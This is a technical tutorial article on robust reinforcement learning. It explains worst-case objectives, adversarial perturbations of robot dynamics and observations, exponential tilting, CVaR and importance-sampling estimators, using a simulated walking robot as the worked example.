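# Getting worst-case training data in robust reinforcement learning: importance weighting and adversarial rollouts

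## Robust reinforcement learning and the data it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Robust reinforcement learning aims to keep performance good even when conditions are worse than in ordinary training, because a sensor drifts, the floor is slippery or somebody interferes on purpose. It is needed largely because programs are trained in simulators. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy learned in an idealised environment may fail catastrophically if that environment changes slightly. A program needs experience of bad conditions to prepare for them, and ordinary training provides very little. Researchers can supply more by giving extra weight to the rare bad parts of ordinary experience, or by letting an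 adversary interfere with the program and recording what happens.

### A walking robot

Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a simulated two-legged robot and a common test case. The program that controls the robot is the agent, and everything else, including the robot's body and the floor, is the environment. At each step the agent receives a state, here 17 numbers for the positions and speeds of the body parts, and returns an action, here six torques, one per joint. The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the rule that links state to action, and it gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The physics then produces a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, called the transition kernel. The agent also receives a reward, which is one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. State, action, reward and next state make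 up one transition.

A sequence of transitions is called a trajectory, or rollout. A Walker2D episode starts with the robot upright, apart from a tiny random offset. It normally ends when the torso sinks below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian, or after 1,000 steps (eight seconds of simulated time) if neither happens. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that shrinks later rewards: $R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Without the discount, a robot that walks at one metre per second gets a reward of nearly 2 per step, so its return is about 2,000 for a full episode and about 400 if it falls at step 200.

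Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, write the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps as

$$p(\tau\mid\pi)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The product alternates between choices of the agent and responses of the environment. Training can change only the $\pi$ terms.

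Returns are noisy, so most algorithms also learn to predict them. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage of the action over the policy's usual behaviour in that state. If $V$ is 900 in mid-stride and a particular set of torques leads to a return of 880 on average, the advantage is −20 and training should make those torques less likely. A critic is a learned estimate of these quantities. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes actor-critic methods, which train a critic alongside the policy (the "actor") to reduce the noise in the policy's updates.

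### The worst case as an objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J_P(\pi)$ in one environment with kernel $P$. The robust version replaces that one environment by an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ of possible environments and judges each policy by the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;J_P(\pi).$$

Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the worst environment depends on the policy. A policy that runs fast may perform worst on ice, while one that shuffles may perform worst at a doorstep.

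Chi and colleagues build the uncertainty set around the nominal kernel, the one that governs ordinary training, and include every kernel within a chosen distance $\sigma$ of it. At $\sigma=0$ the robust problem is the ordinary one. They apply the limit separately to each state and action because the problem is NP-hard for uncertainty sets in general, as Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*. This means that no known efficient method works in every case. Treating each state and action separately allows the floor to be icy under one step and sticky under the next, which real floors seldom are, so the resulting policy may guard against combinations that never occur.

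Wang and colleagues observe that the worst kernel in the set is an ordinary kernel. Anyone who could simulate it could get a robust policy by running a standard algorithm in it, provided they kept updating the kernel as the policy changed. Their small example is a grid with a cliff along one side and a slight chance of slipping. At the nominal slipping rates, the best route still runs along the edge, but under the worst kernel it tends to stay away from it. The learned route therefore depends on how often slips occur in the training data.

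The choice of set strongly affects what the policy learns. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak produce no useful robustness. A policy also gains little protection against anything the set leaves out. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to push a simulated four-legged robot along its direction of travel and to one side only, then retrained the robot against those pushes. When a new adversary could also push to the other side, the robot fell again, and the new adversary favoured the side missing from the robot's training.

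Max-min training also differs from the common practice of training under randomly chosen conditions. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes one form of this practice, dynamics randomisation, as maximising expected performance over a distribution of environment parameters such as mass or friction. A policy can perform well on average and still fail badly in a small part of the parameter range.

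### What an adversary may control

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) divides adversaries into those that attack observations and those that attack dynamics, while *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) separates disruptions of observations, actions and the environment. For the question of data, classifying adversaries by the part of the trajectory formula they change is more useful, and gives four kinds.

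An adversary with control over observations changes the agent's input but not the environment. The agent receives $\tilde s$ in place of $s$, so $\pi(a\mid s)$ becomes $\pi(a\mid\tilde s)$. In the setting that Andam and colleagues use, each coordinate of $\tilde s$ may differ from the true one by at most a budget $\epsilon$. Even small errors can make a controller fail. Shi and colleagues made a physical ANYmal robot lose its balance on flat ground by combining hostile steering commands with tilt errors of at most 3 degrees, although its controller had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest. The attack failed when tilt errors were limited to 2 degrees. The robot's own tilt estimates can be off by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, so the attack was plausible.

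An adversary that controls forces or dynamics changes $P$. It may push the robot at every step, or set the mass or friction once and hold it for the whole episode. Fixing these parameters gives the adversary less freedom, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting disturbances as more plausible for that reason. Gu and colleagues class tampering with the agent's actions separately, but it has much the same effect, because it changes which next state follows the agent's chosen action.

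Some adversaries choose only the initial conditions of an episode, $\rho_0$. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), the adversary picks the starting pose of a simulated humanoid or the shape of the track for a simulated car. It may pick only conditions that the ordinary distribution could have produced.

Finally, many agents train on a mix of tasks, where each task has some probability of being drawn for the next episode. An adversary that controls these probabilities can send the robot to the stairs more often and to level ground less often, but it cannot make the stairs steeper. Every task already occurs in the ordinary data, so reweighting the episodes can reproduce this adversary's effect exactly. Reweighting may not be enough when the adversary can give the robot a well-timed push at every step, because the pushes may lead to states that no ordinary episode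 contains.

Real failures often combine these channels. In simulation, Shi and colleagues tested the ANYmal controller against steering commands, tilt errors and forces on the feet. Within the limits they set, no single channel could make the robot fall, but every pair could. A worst case computed over one channel may therefore be much too optimistic.

### Why ordinary data fall short

Suppose a trained walker falls in one episode out of 10,000. The probability that a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no falls is then $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of recording at least one fall requires about 30,000 episodes. Falls this rare also barely affect the ordinary objective. On the figures above, a fall reduces that episode's return by 1,600 points, so falls at this rate lower the average return by 0.16 out of 2,000.

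Some real numbers are more extreme than these. After 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid of Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more episodes than the whole of training to have a 95 per cent chance of catching one fall. But when a learned predictor of failure chose the starting poses, finding a fall took a median of 33 episodes across five trained agents.

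More random data is not always a practical solution, either. Shi and colleagues ran four standard tests on a simulated robot, with random pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis, and recorded no falls in 1,000 trials. A trained adversary under the same force limit toppled the robot every time. The tests did not show that random pushes are harmless, because zero falls in 1,000 trials is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. The adversary probably did so much better because it could push in a harmful sequence. If a fall takes twenty pushes in a row in the harmful direction, and a random push goes that way half the time, only about one random sequence in a million will cause a fall. A policy trained with random pushes did withstand larger forces than one trained without them, but a learned adversary could still make it fall.

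### Two ways to get the missing data

Reweighting keeps the ordinary episodes and changes how much each one counts. It multiplies each sample's contribution by an importance weight, which is the sample's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Suppose falls make up one episode in 10 under the worst-case distribution and one in 10,000 under the ordinary one, and the two distributions differ in nothing else. Each recorded fall then counts 1,000 times, and every other episode about 0.9 times. Andam and colleagues apply reweighting to attacks on observations, and their method, Advis, needs no environment steps beyond those of standard training. The weakness of reweighting is that a batch of 1,000 episodes may contain no falls to reweight, and if it contains exactly one, that episode outweighs the other 999 combined.

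Adversarial rollouts change the episodes themselves. Researchers build an adversary, commonly a second learner rewarded when the agent does badly, let it act within agreed limits, and store the resulting transitions with equal weight. Shi and colleagues retrained the ANYmal controller with a 5 per cent chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. A new adversary then failed to topple the controller within the original limits, and the controller's accuracy in following commands hardly changed. The method requires new episodes and usually another learner, which Andam and colleagues estimate roughly doubles the computation in one well-known version. It also depends on the adversary's skill. A mediocre adversary produces bad data that may be far from the worst case, and researchers can't tell from the data how far.

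Estimating a worst-case return requires different data from training a policy to improve it. To estimate the return of a fixed policy accurately, the data must include every kind of failure in the right proportion, or carry weights that restore the proportion. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about failure rates. Their adversary needs only one example to find a failure, but it must sample from all the possible failures to estimate how often an agent fails. Training needs less accuracy, since an update only has to move the policy in a useful direction. But training also keeps changing the policy and with it the worst case, so the failures of an early version may be little guide to the weaknesses of a later one. Advis combines the two tasks by estimating the worst-case return from weighted trajectories and using the estimate in the training loss.

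### On-policy and off-policy learning

How long data stay useful depends on the learning algorithm too. On-policy methods learn from actions that the current policy chose, so they need fresh data as the policy changes. Off-policy methods learn about a target policy using data from a different policy, called the behaviour policy, which may be an older version of the agent, a hand-written controller or a human demonstrator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes on-policy methods as generally simpler and more reliable, and off-policy methods as more flexible but less stable and often slower to converge.

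The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe which policy chose the actions, not what the environment was like. A walker that follows its current policy produces on-policy data whether or not an adversary is shoving it, but the data collected without the adversary are the wrong data for the worst case. When the adversary falsifies observations, the agent chooses its torques in response to the false observation $\tilde s$. A learner that records those torques under the true state $s$ will treat them as the policy's choices in $s$, where the policy might hardly ever make them.

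*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, an on-policy method on which many robust algorithms build. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, estimates the advantage of each action using a critic, and makes several passes over the batch before collecting a new one. In each pass it multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, which is a one-step importance weight. It clips this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to move the policy further on the same batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the ratio, where an untrained random policy scores 0. The second average is negative because of a very low score on one task. However, these ratios compare a policy with a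 recent version of itself, which is a much smaller change than going from ordinary data to the worst case.

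## The worst-case sampling distribution

Reweighting and adversarial rollouts are two ways to get the data the agent would collect under the worst adversary its designers allow. Designers commonly limit how far the adversary may shift the probabilities of the next state, consider only the worst fraction of episodes, or limit changes to the mix of tasks. In each case, the worst-case distribution is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight that depends on how well the agent does.

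### Tilting the next state

Suppose the walker is in mid-stride and has chosen its torques. In ordinary training, it then has a 0.90 probability of landing cleanly, a 0.09 probability of stumbling, and a 0.01 probability of lurching so far forward that it always falls. If the values of these next states are 10, 5 and 0, the expected value is 9.45.

The adversary may replace these nominal probabilities $\hat p$ with its own probabilities $p$, within a budget $\epsilon$ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

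$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}\le\epsilon.$$

The ratio inside the logarithm is the importance weight, so the divergence is the average log weight under the adversary's distribution. It is zero if the adversary changes nothing. With any finite budget, the adversary cannot give probability to a next state that ordinary training never produces, because the divergence would then be infinite.

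Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, derive the adversary's best choice with Lagrange multipliers. The adversary minimises $\sum_x p(x)V(x)$ while keeping to the budget and making the probabilities sum to one. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the budget and $\mu$ for the sum, setting the derivative for each $p(x)$ to zero gives

$$V(x)+\lambda\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}+1\right)+\mu=0.$$

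The log weight is therefore $-V(x)/\lambda$ plus a constant that is the same for every next state. Writing $\eta$ for $1/\lambda$ and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one gives

$$p_\eta(x)=\frac{\hat p(x)\,e^{-\eta V(x)}}{Z(\eta)},\qquad Z(\eta)=\sum_x\hat p(x)\,e^{-\eta V(x)}.$$

This operation is called exponential tilting. With $\eta=0.5$, the factors $e^{-\eta V}$ for the clean landing, the stumble and the lurch are 0.0067, 0.082 and 1. Multiplying them by the nominal probabilities gives 0.0061, 0.0074 and 0.0100, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.259, 0.315 and 0.426. The expected value falls from 9.45 to about 4.16. A lurch now counts about 43 times as much as in ordinary data, a stumble 3.5 times and a clean landing 0.29 times. Wang and colleagues describe the same formula in terms of a threshold. Next states with values below the threshold, which is about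 7.5 here, gain probability, and those above it lose some.

### One temperature for the whole problem

The budget determines $\eta$. Substituting the tilted distribution into the adversary's problem leaves a search over a single number, which is the dual problem:

$$\min_{D(p\|\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb E_p[V]\;=\;\max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac1\eta\log Z(\eta)-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}.$$

The original problem has one unknown for every possible next state, which means infinitely many for a robot with continuous positions. Kim and Sreenath show that the slope of the dual is $(\epsilon-D(p_\eta\|\hat p))/\eta^2$, so the dual is largest where the tilted distribution's divergence equals the budget. The divergence rises with $\eta$ as long as the next states differ in value, so a computer can find the right $\eta$ by bisection, raising it when the divergence is under budget and lowering it when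 it is over. In the example, $\eta=0.5$ corresponds to a budget of 1.67, and the dual equals 7.506 minus 3.345, which is again 4.16.

Researchers call $1/\eta$ the temperature and $\eta$ the inverse temperature, by analogy with statistical physics. The table lists results for other settings.

| $\eta$ | Clean landing | Stumble | Lurch | Expected value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 9.45 | 0 |
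| 0.1 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 9.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.674 | 0.235 | 0.091 | 7.91 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.426 | 4.16 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.32 | 4.22 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.61 |

Even small budgets noticeably reduce the expected value. For a small $\epsilon$, the loss is roughly $\sqrt{2\epsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is the variance of the next state's value in ordinary training. Cutting the budget to a quarter therefore only halves the loss, approximately. Kim and Sreenath find the same square-root relationship between the budget and the gap between a policy's ordinary and worst-case values.

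A short cut is to draw several next states from the simulator and keep the one with the lowest value, but the result then depends on the batch size instead of the limit that the designers chose. If the $m$ samples are distinct and equally likely, putting all the probability on one of them multiplies its probability by $m$, so the divergence is $\log m$. A budget of 1.67 permits this with five samples ($\log 5\approx1.61$) but not with six ($\log 6\approx1.79$) or more. In the three-state example, a batch of 500 draws contains a lurch more than 99 per cent of the time, so the short cut nearly always gives a value of 0 when the correct answer is 4.16. With five draws, there is a 59 per cent chance that every landing is clean, and the short cut then gives 10.

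The right $\eta$ also depends on the units of reward. If the values were 1, 0.5 and 0, we would need $\eta=5$ to get the tilted probabilities above. The right $\eta$ also varies across states and actions, because keeping the budget equal requires a larger $\eta$ where the next states differ less in value. Wang and colleagues use a single temperature throughout, which is simpler but in effect gives the adversary a different budget at each step.

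Tilting also requires the next state to be random. A simulator such as Walker2D produces only one next state for a given state and action, so reweighting changes nothing. In their robot experiments, Wang and colleagues add random noise to the actions, while Kim and Sreenath draw next states from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters.

Other measures of distance lead to other worst cases. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) limits the size of the change in the probabilities instead of the average log ratio. If the limit is on the total absolute change, the adversary takes probability from the best next state and gives it to the worst. Moving 0.2 in the example gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.09 and 0.21. The adversary could make the same move even if lurches had never occurred in training, and then no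 reweighting of ordinary data could reproduce the result. Kumar and colleagues accept that their sets may include "absurd models". A KL budget suits reweighting better because its worst case is always a reweighted version of the ordinary distribution.

### Separate choices at each state

The calculation so far covers one step. Most of the theory extends it to whole episodes by assuming rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. The assumption is called rectangularity because the uncertainty set is a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes sa-rectangular sets, where the adversary chooses separately for each pair of state and action, from s-rectangular sets, where it chooses separately only for each state. *Efficient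 Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) studies s-rectangular sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget. If the adversary makes one action more dangerous, it has less of the budget left for the others, so the agent may do best by choosing its actions at random.

Rectangularity turns the adversary's task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In each state, the adversary's "action" is a choice of next-state distribution, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Standard dynamic programming can solve this problem because the adversary can minimise the value of each state separately. For an sa-rectangular set, the worst-case value of a policy satisfies

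$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\right].$$

If the reward depends on the next state, it moves inside the minimum. With a KL budget, the minimum is the one-temperature problem above.

The tilt uses values under the worst dynamics, which themselves depend on the tilt. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the values under the current dynamics, use them to tilt the nominal dynamics, and repeat. They prove that each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this guarantees that the error halves every 69 rounds.

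Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof can be pictured as a traveller on a road network who earns a point at each visit to the home town. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, and the probabilities must sum to one both for the roads out of each town and for the roads into it. The adversary tries to delay every return home, and the longest possible delay is a tour that visits every other town once before returning. Deciding whether a network has such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. The difficulty arises because the constraint on roads into a town links the adversary's choices in different towns. Grand-Clément also shows that dynamic programming gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount only if the uncertainty set, expanded to include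 all mixtures of its members, is s-rectangular.

This convenience often makes the adversary too strong, because it gets a fresh budget at every step. Suppose the walker faces the same three-way gamble 20 times. In ordinary training, the chance of at least one lurch is 18 per cent. An adversary that tilts each step with $\eta=0.1$ uses a budget of 0.021 per step and raises the chance to 40 per cent. If a single budget of 0.021 had to cover all 20 steps, no adversary could raise the chance above about 27 per cent. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a single fixed budget for the whole kernel as a simple example of a non-rectangular set.

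*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proposes making all the transition probabilities depend on a small number of shared factors, such as friction, and letting the adversary choose only those factors. This is one way to rule out a floor that is icy under one step and sticky under the next. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) presents this r-rectangular model as one of the main remedies for overly cautious policies. But Grand-Clément shows that the model is tractable only under extra assumptions, such as rewards that do not depend on the next state. When rewards do depend on the next state, computing the worst case is NP-hard even with one shared factor. Walker2D's reward for forward speed depends on the next state, so the more realistic adversary brings back the computational problem that rectangularity removed.

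### The worst fraction of episodes

Designers can also leave the dynamics alone and ask how the agent does in its worst episodes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, write the distribution of those episodes as

$$p_\alpha(\tau)=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbf 1[R(\tau)\le q_\alpha]\;p(\tau\mid\pi),$$

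where $q_\alpha$ is the return that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula discards every episode above the cut-off, keeps the rest in their ordinary proportions, and divides by $\alpha$ so that the total is one. For the worst 5 per cent, each remaining episode has a weight of 20.

The three outcomes can also be treated as whole episodes with returns of 10, 5 and 0. The worst tenth consists of all the stumbles and lurches, so the tail distribution is 0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the CVaR is 4.5. At $\alpha=0.05$ the cut-off falls among the stumbles, which all have the same return, so the tail includes only 0.04 of their 0.09 probability to make up the 5 per cent. The tail distribution becomes 0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the CVaR is 4.

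CVaR gives the very worst outcomes less weight than tilting does. At $\alpha=0.1$, a lurch and a stumble both get a weight of 10, whereas tilting with $\eta=0.5$ gives the lurch 43 and the stumble 3.5. CVaR is also a worst case, the lowest average return under any distribution that multiplies each episode's probability by at most $1/\alpha$. This cap matters in practice because very large weights make estimates noisy.

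A low return may come from bad conditions or from the agent's own random choice of actions, and the tail distribution makes both more common. In the trajectory formula, it changes the $\pi$ terms as well as the $P$ terms, while an adversary that controls only the floor can change only the $P$ terms. A CVaR target and a worst-case floor can therefore require different data, even if they lead to the same average return. Greenberg and colleagues separate the two causes in training by changing only the conditions of an episode, such as the hour at which a self-driving car collects data.

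### The mix of tasks

When an agent trains on several tasks, the adversary can choose how often each one comes up. Raw returns are a poor guide here, since a low return may be excellent on one task and terrible on another. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, use the return gap instead: $g_i$ is the amount by which the agent falls short of a target return on task $i$, or zero if it reaches the target. The adversary picks the task probabilities $q_i$ that maximise the average gap, within a KL budget around equal sampling. The derivation is the same as for next states, except that the adversary now wants high numbers, which removes the minus sign:

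$$q_i=\frac{e^{\eta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta g_j}}.$$

This function is the softmax. Suppose the gaps, as fractions of the target, are 0.1 for walking on level ground, 0.3 for a slope and 0.8 for stairs. With $\eta=3$, the agent would spend about 9 per cent of its episodes on level ground, 17 per cent on the slope and 74 per cent on the stairs. If the ordinary mix of tasks is uneven, each exponential must also be multiplied by the task's ordinary probability.

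As $\eta$ grows, the stairs take up nearly all the training. Corrado and colleagues give three reasons to avoid this. The worst task changes during training, so the target would jump from one task to another. Practice on the stairs may not help the agent on the slope. The agent would also visit the other tasks too rarely to estimate their gaps reliably. The KL budget restrains the adversary, which also helps the learner by limiting these problems.

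### A moving target

All these distributions depend on the current policy. Suppose training teaches the walker to recover from most lurches, so that the value of a lurch rises from 0 to 8 while the other values stay the same. The old tilted distribution still puts 43 per cent of its probability on lurches, and the expected value under it is now 7.57. But an adversary with the same budget of 1.67 could lower the expected value to 5.70 by putting 86 per cent on stumbles. The weight on a lurch should therefore fall from 43 to about 0.8, which is less than its weight in ordinary data. Keeping the old weights would mean training the walker on a problem it has largely solved and overestimating its worst-case value by nearly 2.

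A trained adversary becomes outdated in the same way, because it has learned to cause lurches. The problem also arises without a KL budget. Greenberg and colleagues use a maze in which a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and deducts 32 points on average when the agent takes a short cut. For an agent that takes the short cut, the worst episodes are those in which the guard imposes a large penalty. Once the agent learns to go the long way round, the guard makes no difference, and the agent has nothing more to learn from episodes chosen for their large penalties.

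The worst-case kernel can still depend on the policy when the uncertainty set is rectangular. Grand-Clément shows that for sa-rectangular sets the best achievable worst-case return is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits first, but points out that this does not make any single kernel the worst for every policy. Both methods therefore have to keep updating their target. Updating the weights takes much less work, because it requires only up-to-date values for the stored transitions, while a stale adversary needs more training and fresh episodes. But new weights do not update the transitions themselves, which came from an older policy and may include few of the states that the current one visits.

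## Importance weights and the variance they bring

Under a KL budget, ordinary data are in principle enough to estimate the worst case. The practical obstacle is variance, because an estimate that depends heavily on a few rare outcomes changes a lot from one batch to the next.

### Changing the distribution under an average

Suppose we want the average of a quantity $f(x)$ under a target distribution $p$ but can sample only from a proposal distribution $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives the change-of-measure identity:

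$$\mathbb E_p[f]=\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\mathbb E_q[w f],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The identity holds only if $q(x)$ is positive wherever $p(x)f(x)$ is not zero, which a finite KL budget guarantees.

In the three-state example with $\eta=0.5$, the weights to three figures are 0.287 for a clean landing, 3.50 for a stumble and 42.6 for a lurch. The weighted average under ordinary probabilities, $0.90\times0.287\times10+0.09\times3.50\times5+0.01\times42.6\times0$, is again 4.16. Setting $f=1$ in the identity shows that the weights must average 1 under the proposal.

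### Which factors cancel

For whole trajectories, the weight is a ratio of two long products. If the target and the proposal differ only in the policy, with $\pi'$ as the target policy and $\pi$ as the behaviour policy, most of it cancels:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

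The environment's transition probabilities cancel in the importance weight, so a learner can compute the weight without a model of the environment. The same holds when an adversary falsifies observations, because this also changes only the policy factors, and Advis relies on this.

When an adversary changes the dynamics from $P$ to $\tilde P$, the policy's action probabilities cancel and a trajectory's importance weight is $\prod_t\tilde P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)/P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. Most simulators can sample a next state but cannot compute its probability. Exponential tilting avoids part of this difficulty because its ratio at each step, $e^{-\eta V(s')}/Z$, contains no transition probabilities. It still requires a critic for $V$ and an estimate of $Z$ for each state and action, and errors in either affect every factor of the product.

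Far more of the importance weight cancels if the adversary chooses something once per episode, such as the floor's friction. Given the friction, the rest of the trajectory has the same probability under both distributions, so the weight is a single ratio of two friction densities, however long the episode lasts. Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to the agent in *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization*. They draw the policy's parameters at random at the start of each episode and reweight only that draw.

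### Four estimators

Let $w_{i,t}$ be the product of the ratios in trajectory $i$ up to and including step $t$, and let $w_i$ be the product over the whole trajectory. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) study four ways to estimate the return from $N$ weighted trajectories. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many batches is correct at any batch size, and consistent if it converges to the correct value as the batch grows.

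| Estimator | Formula | Unbiased | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\frac1N\sum_i w_iR_i$ | Yes | Yes |
| Per-decision | $\frac1N\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^t w_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted | $\sum_i w_iR_i\,\big/\sum_i w_i$ | No | Yes |
| Weighted per-decision | $\sum_t\gamma^t\left(\sum_i w_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}\,\big/\sum_i w_{i,t}\right)$ | No | Yes |

The weighted estimator is biased. With a single sample, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the observed value, which averages 9.45 in the walking example instead of the correct 4.16. With 1,000 samples, the estimate is still about 0.07 too high on average. The bias pulls the estimate towards the average under ordinary conditions, so in robustness work it tends to overstate the agent's performance.

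The last row of the table differs from the formula that Precup and colleagues give, which divides the whole double sum $\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^t w_{i,t}r_{i,t}$ by $\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^t w_{i,t}$. Their formula is not a consistent estimator of the return, although they describe it as consistent. If every episode has two steps with a reward of 1 at each, no discount and all weights equal to 1, the return is 2, but the formula gives 1 for a batch of any size because it computes an average reward per step. Dividing separately at each step solves the problem, provided that episodes that end early stay in the later denominators with their final weight and a reward of zero. Otherwise the estimate for step 500 would be an average over only the walkers that had not yet fallen.

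Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to and including its own step, because a reward cannot depend on what happens after it. The later ratios average 1, so including them leaves the expected value unchanged and usually just adds noise. In a ten-step episode, the ordinary estimator multiplies every reward by all ten ratios, while the per-decision estimator multiplies the first reward by one ratio and the last by all ten.

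Metelli and colleagues show that a per-decision estimate of the return can vary more than the ordinary estimate, even though per-decision weights always vary less than whole-trajectory weights. In their counterexample, the agent always earns 1 at the first step and then chooses between 0 and −1, so the return is 1 or 0. The behaviour policy chooses each with probability 0.5. If the target policy takes the −1 with probability 0.9, the variance per trajectory is 0.01 for the ordinary estimator and 0.81 for the per-decision one. When the agent takes the −1, the per-decision estimator applies the weight of 1.8 only to that reward, while the ordinary estimator applies it to the total return, which is zero.

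The zero point of the reward scale can also affect whether the ordinary or the weighted estimate is more precise. Precup and colleagues observe that the weighted estimate is often faster and more stable, because a very large weight appears in its denominator too. It also can't fall outside the range of the observed returns. In the walking example, though, the ordinary estimate from 1,000 landings has a standard error of 0.13, and the weighted one has 0.56. Lurches have large weights but a value of exactly 0, so they add nothing to the ordinary estimate. If every outcome were worth 10 points more, the ordinary standard error would rise to 1.38 and the weighted one would stay at 0.56. The zero point is usually arbitrary, so the ordinary estimate's advantage here is mostly luck.

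### Effective sample size

For a large batch, the variance of the weighted estimate is approximately $\frac1N\mathbb E_q[w^2(f-\mu)^2]$, where $\mu=\mathbb E_p[f]$. Because $q(x)w(x)=p(x)$, this equals $\frac1N\mathbb E_p[w(f-\mu)^2]$. If large weights are no more likely than small ones to go with extreme values of $f$, the average splits into two factors, $\frac1N\mathbb E_p[w]\,\mathrm{Var}_p(f)$. Drawing $N$ samples directly from the target would give a variance of $\mathrm{Var}_p(f)/N$. The $N$ weighted samples are therefore worth about

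$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{\mathbb E_p[w]}=\frac{N}{\mathbb E_q[w^2]}$$

direct ones. The denominator is the second moment of the weights.

In the example, the second moment of the weights is $0.90\times0.287^2+0.09\times3.50^2+0.01\times42.6^2$, or about 19.4, so the weighted estimate from 1,000 ordinary landings is about as precise as an estimate from 52 landings drawn directly from the worst-case distribution. Both have a standard error of 0.56. Lurches make up 1 per cent of the data and 94 per cent of the second moment. A batch of 1,000 contains about ten of them, and the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how far the actual number is from ten. The formula leaves out $f$, so it doesn't predict the ordinary estimator's 0.13, which is low by luck.

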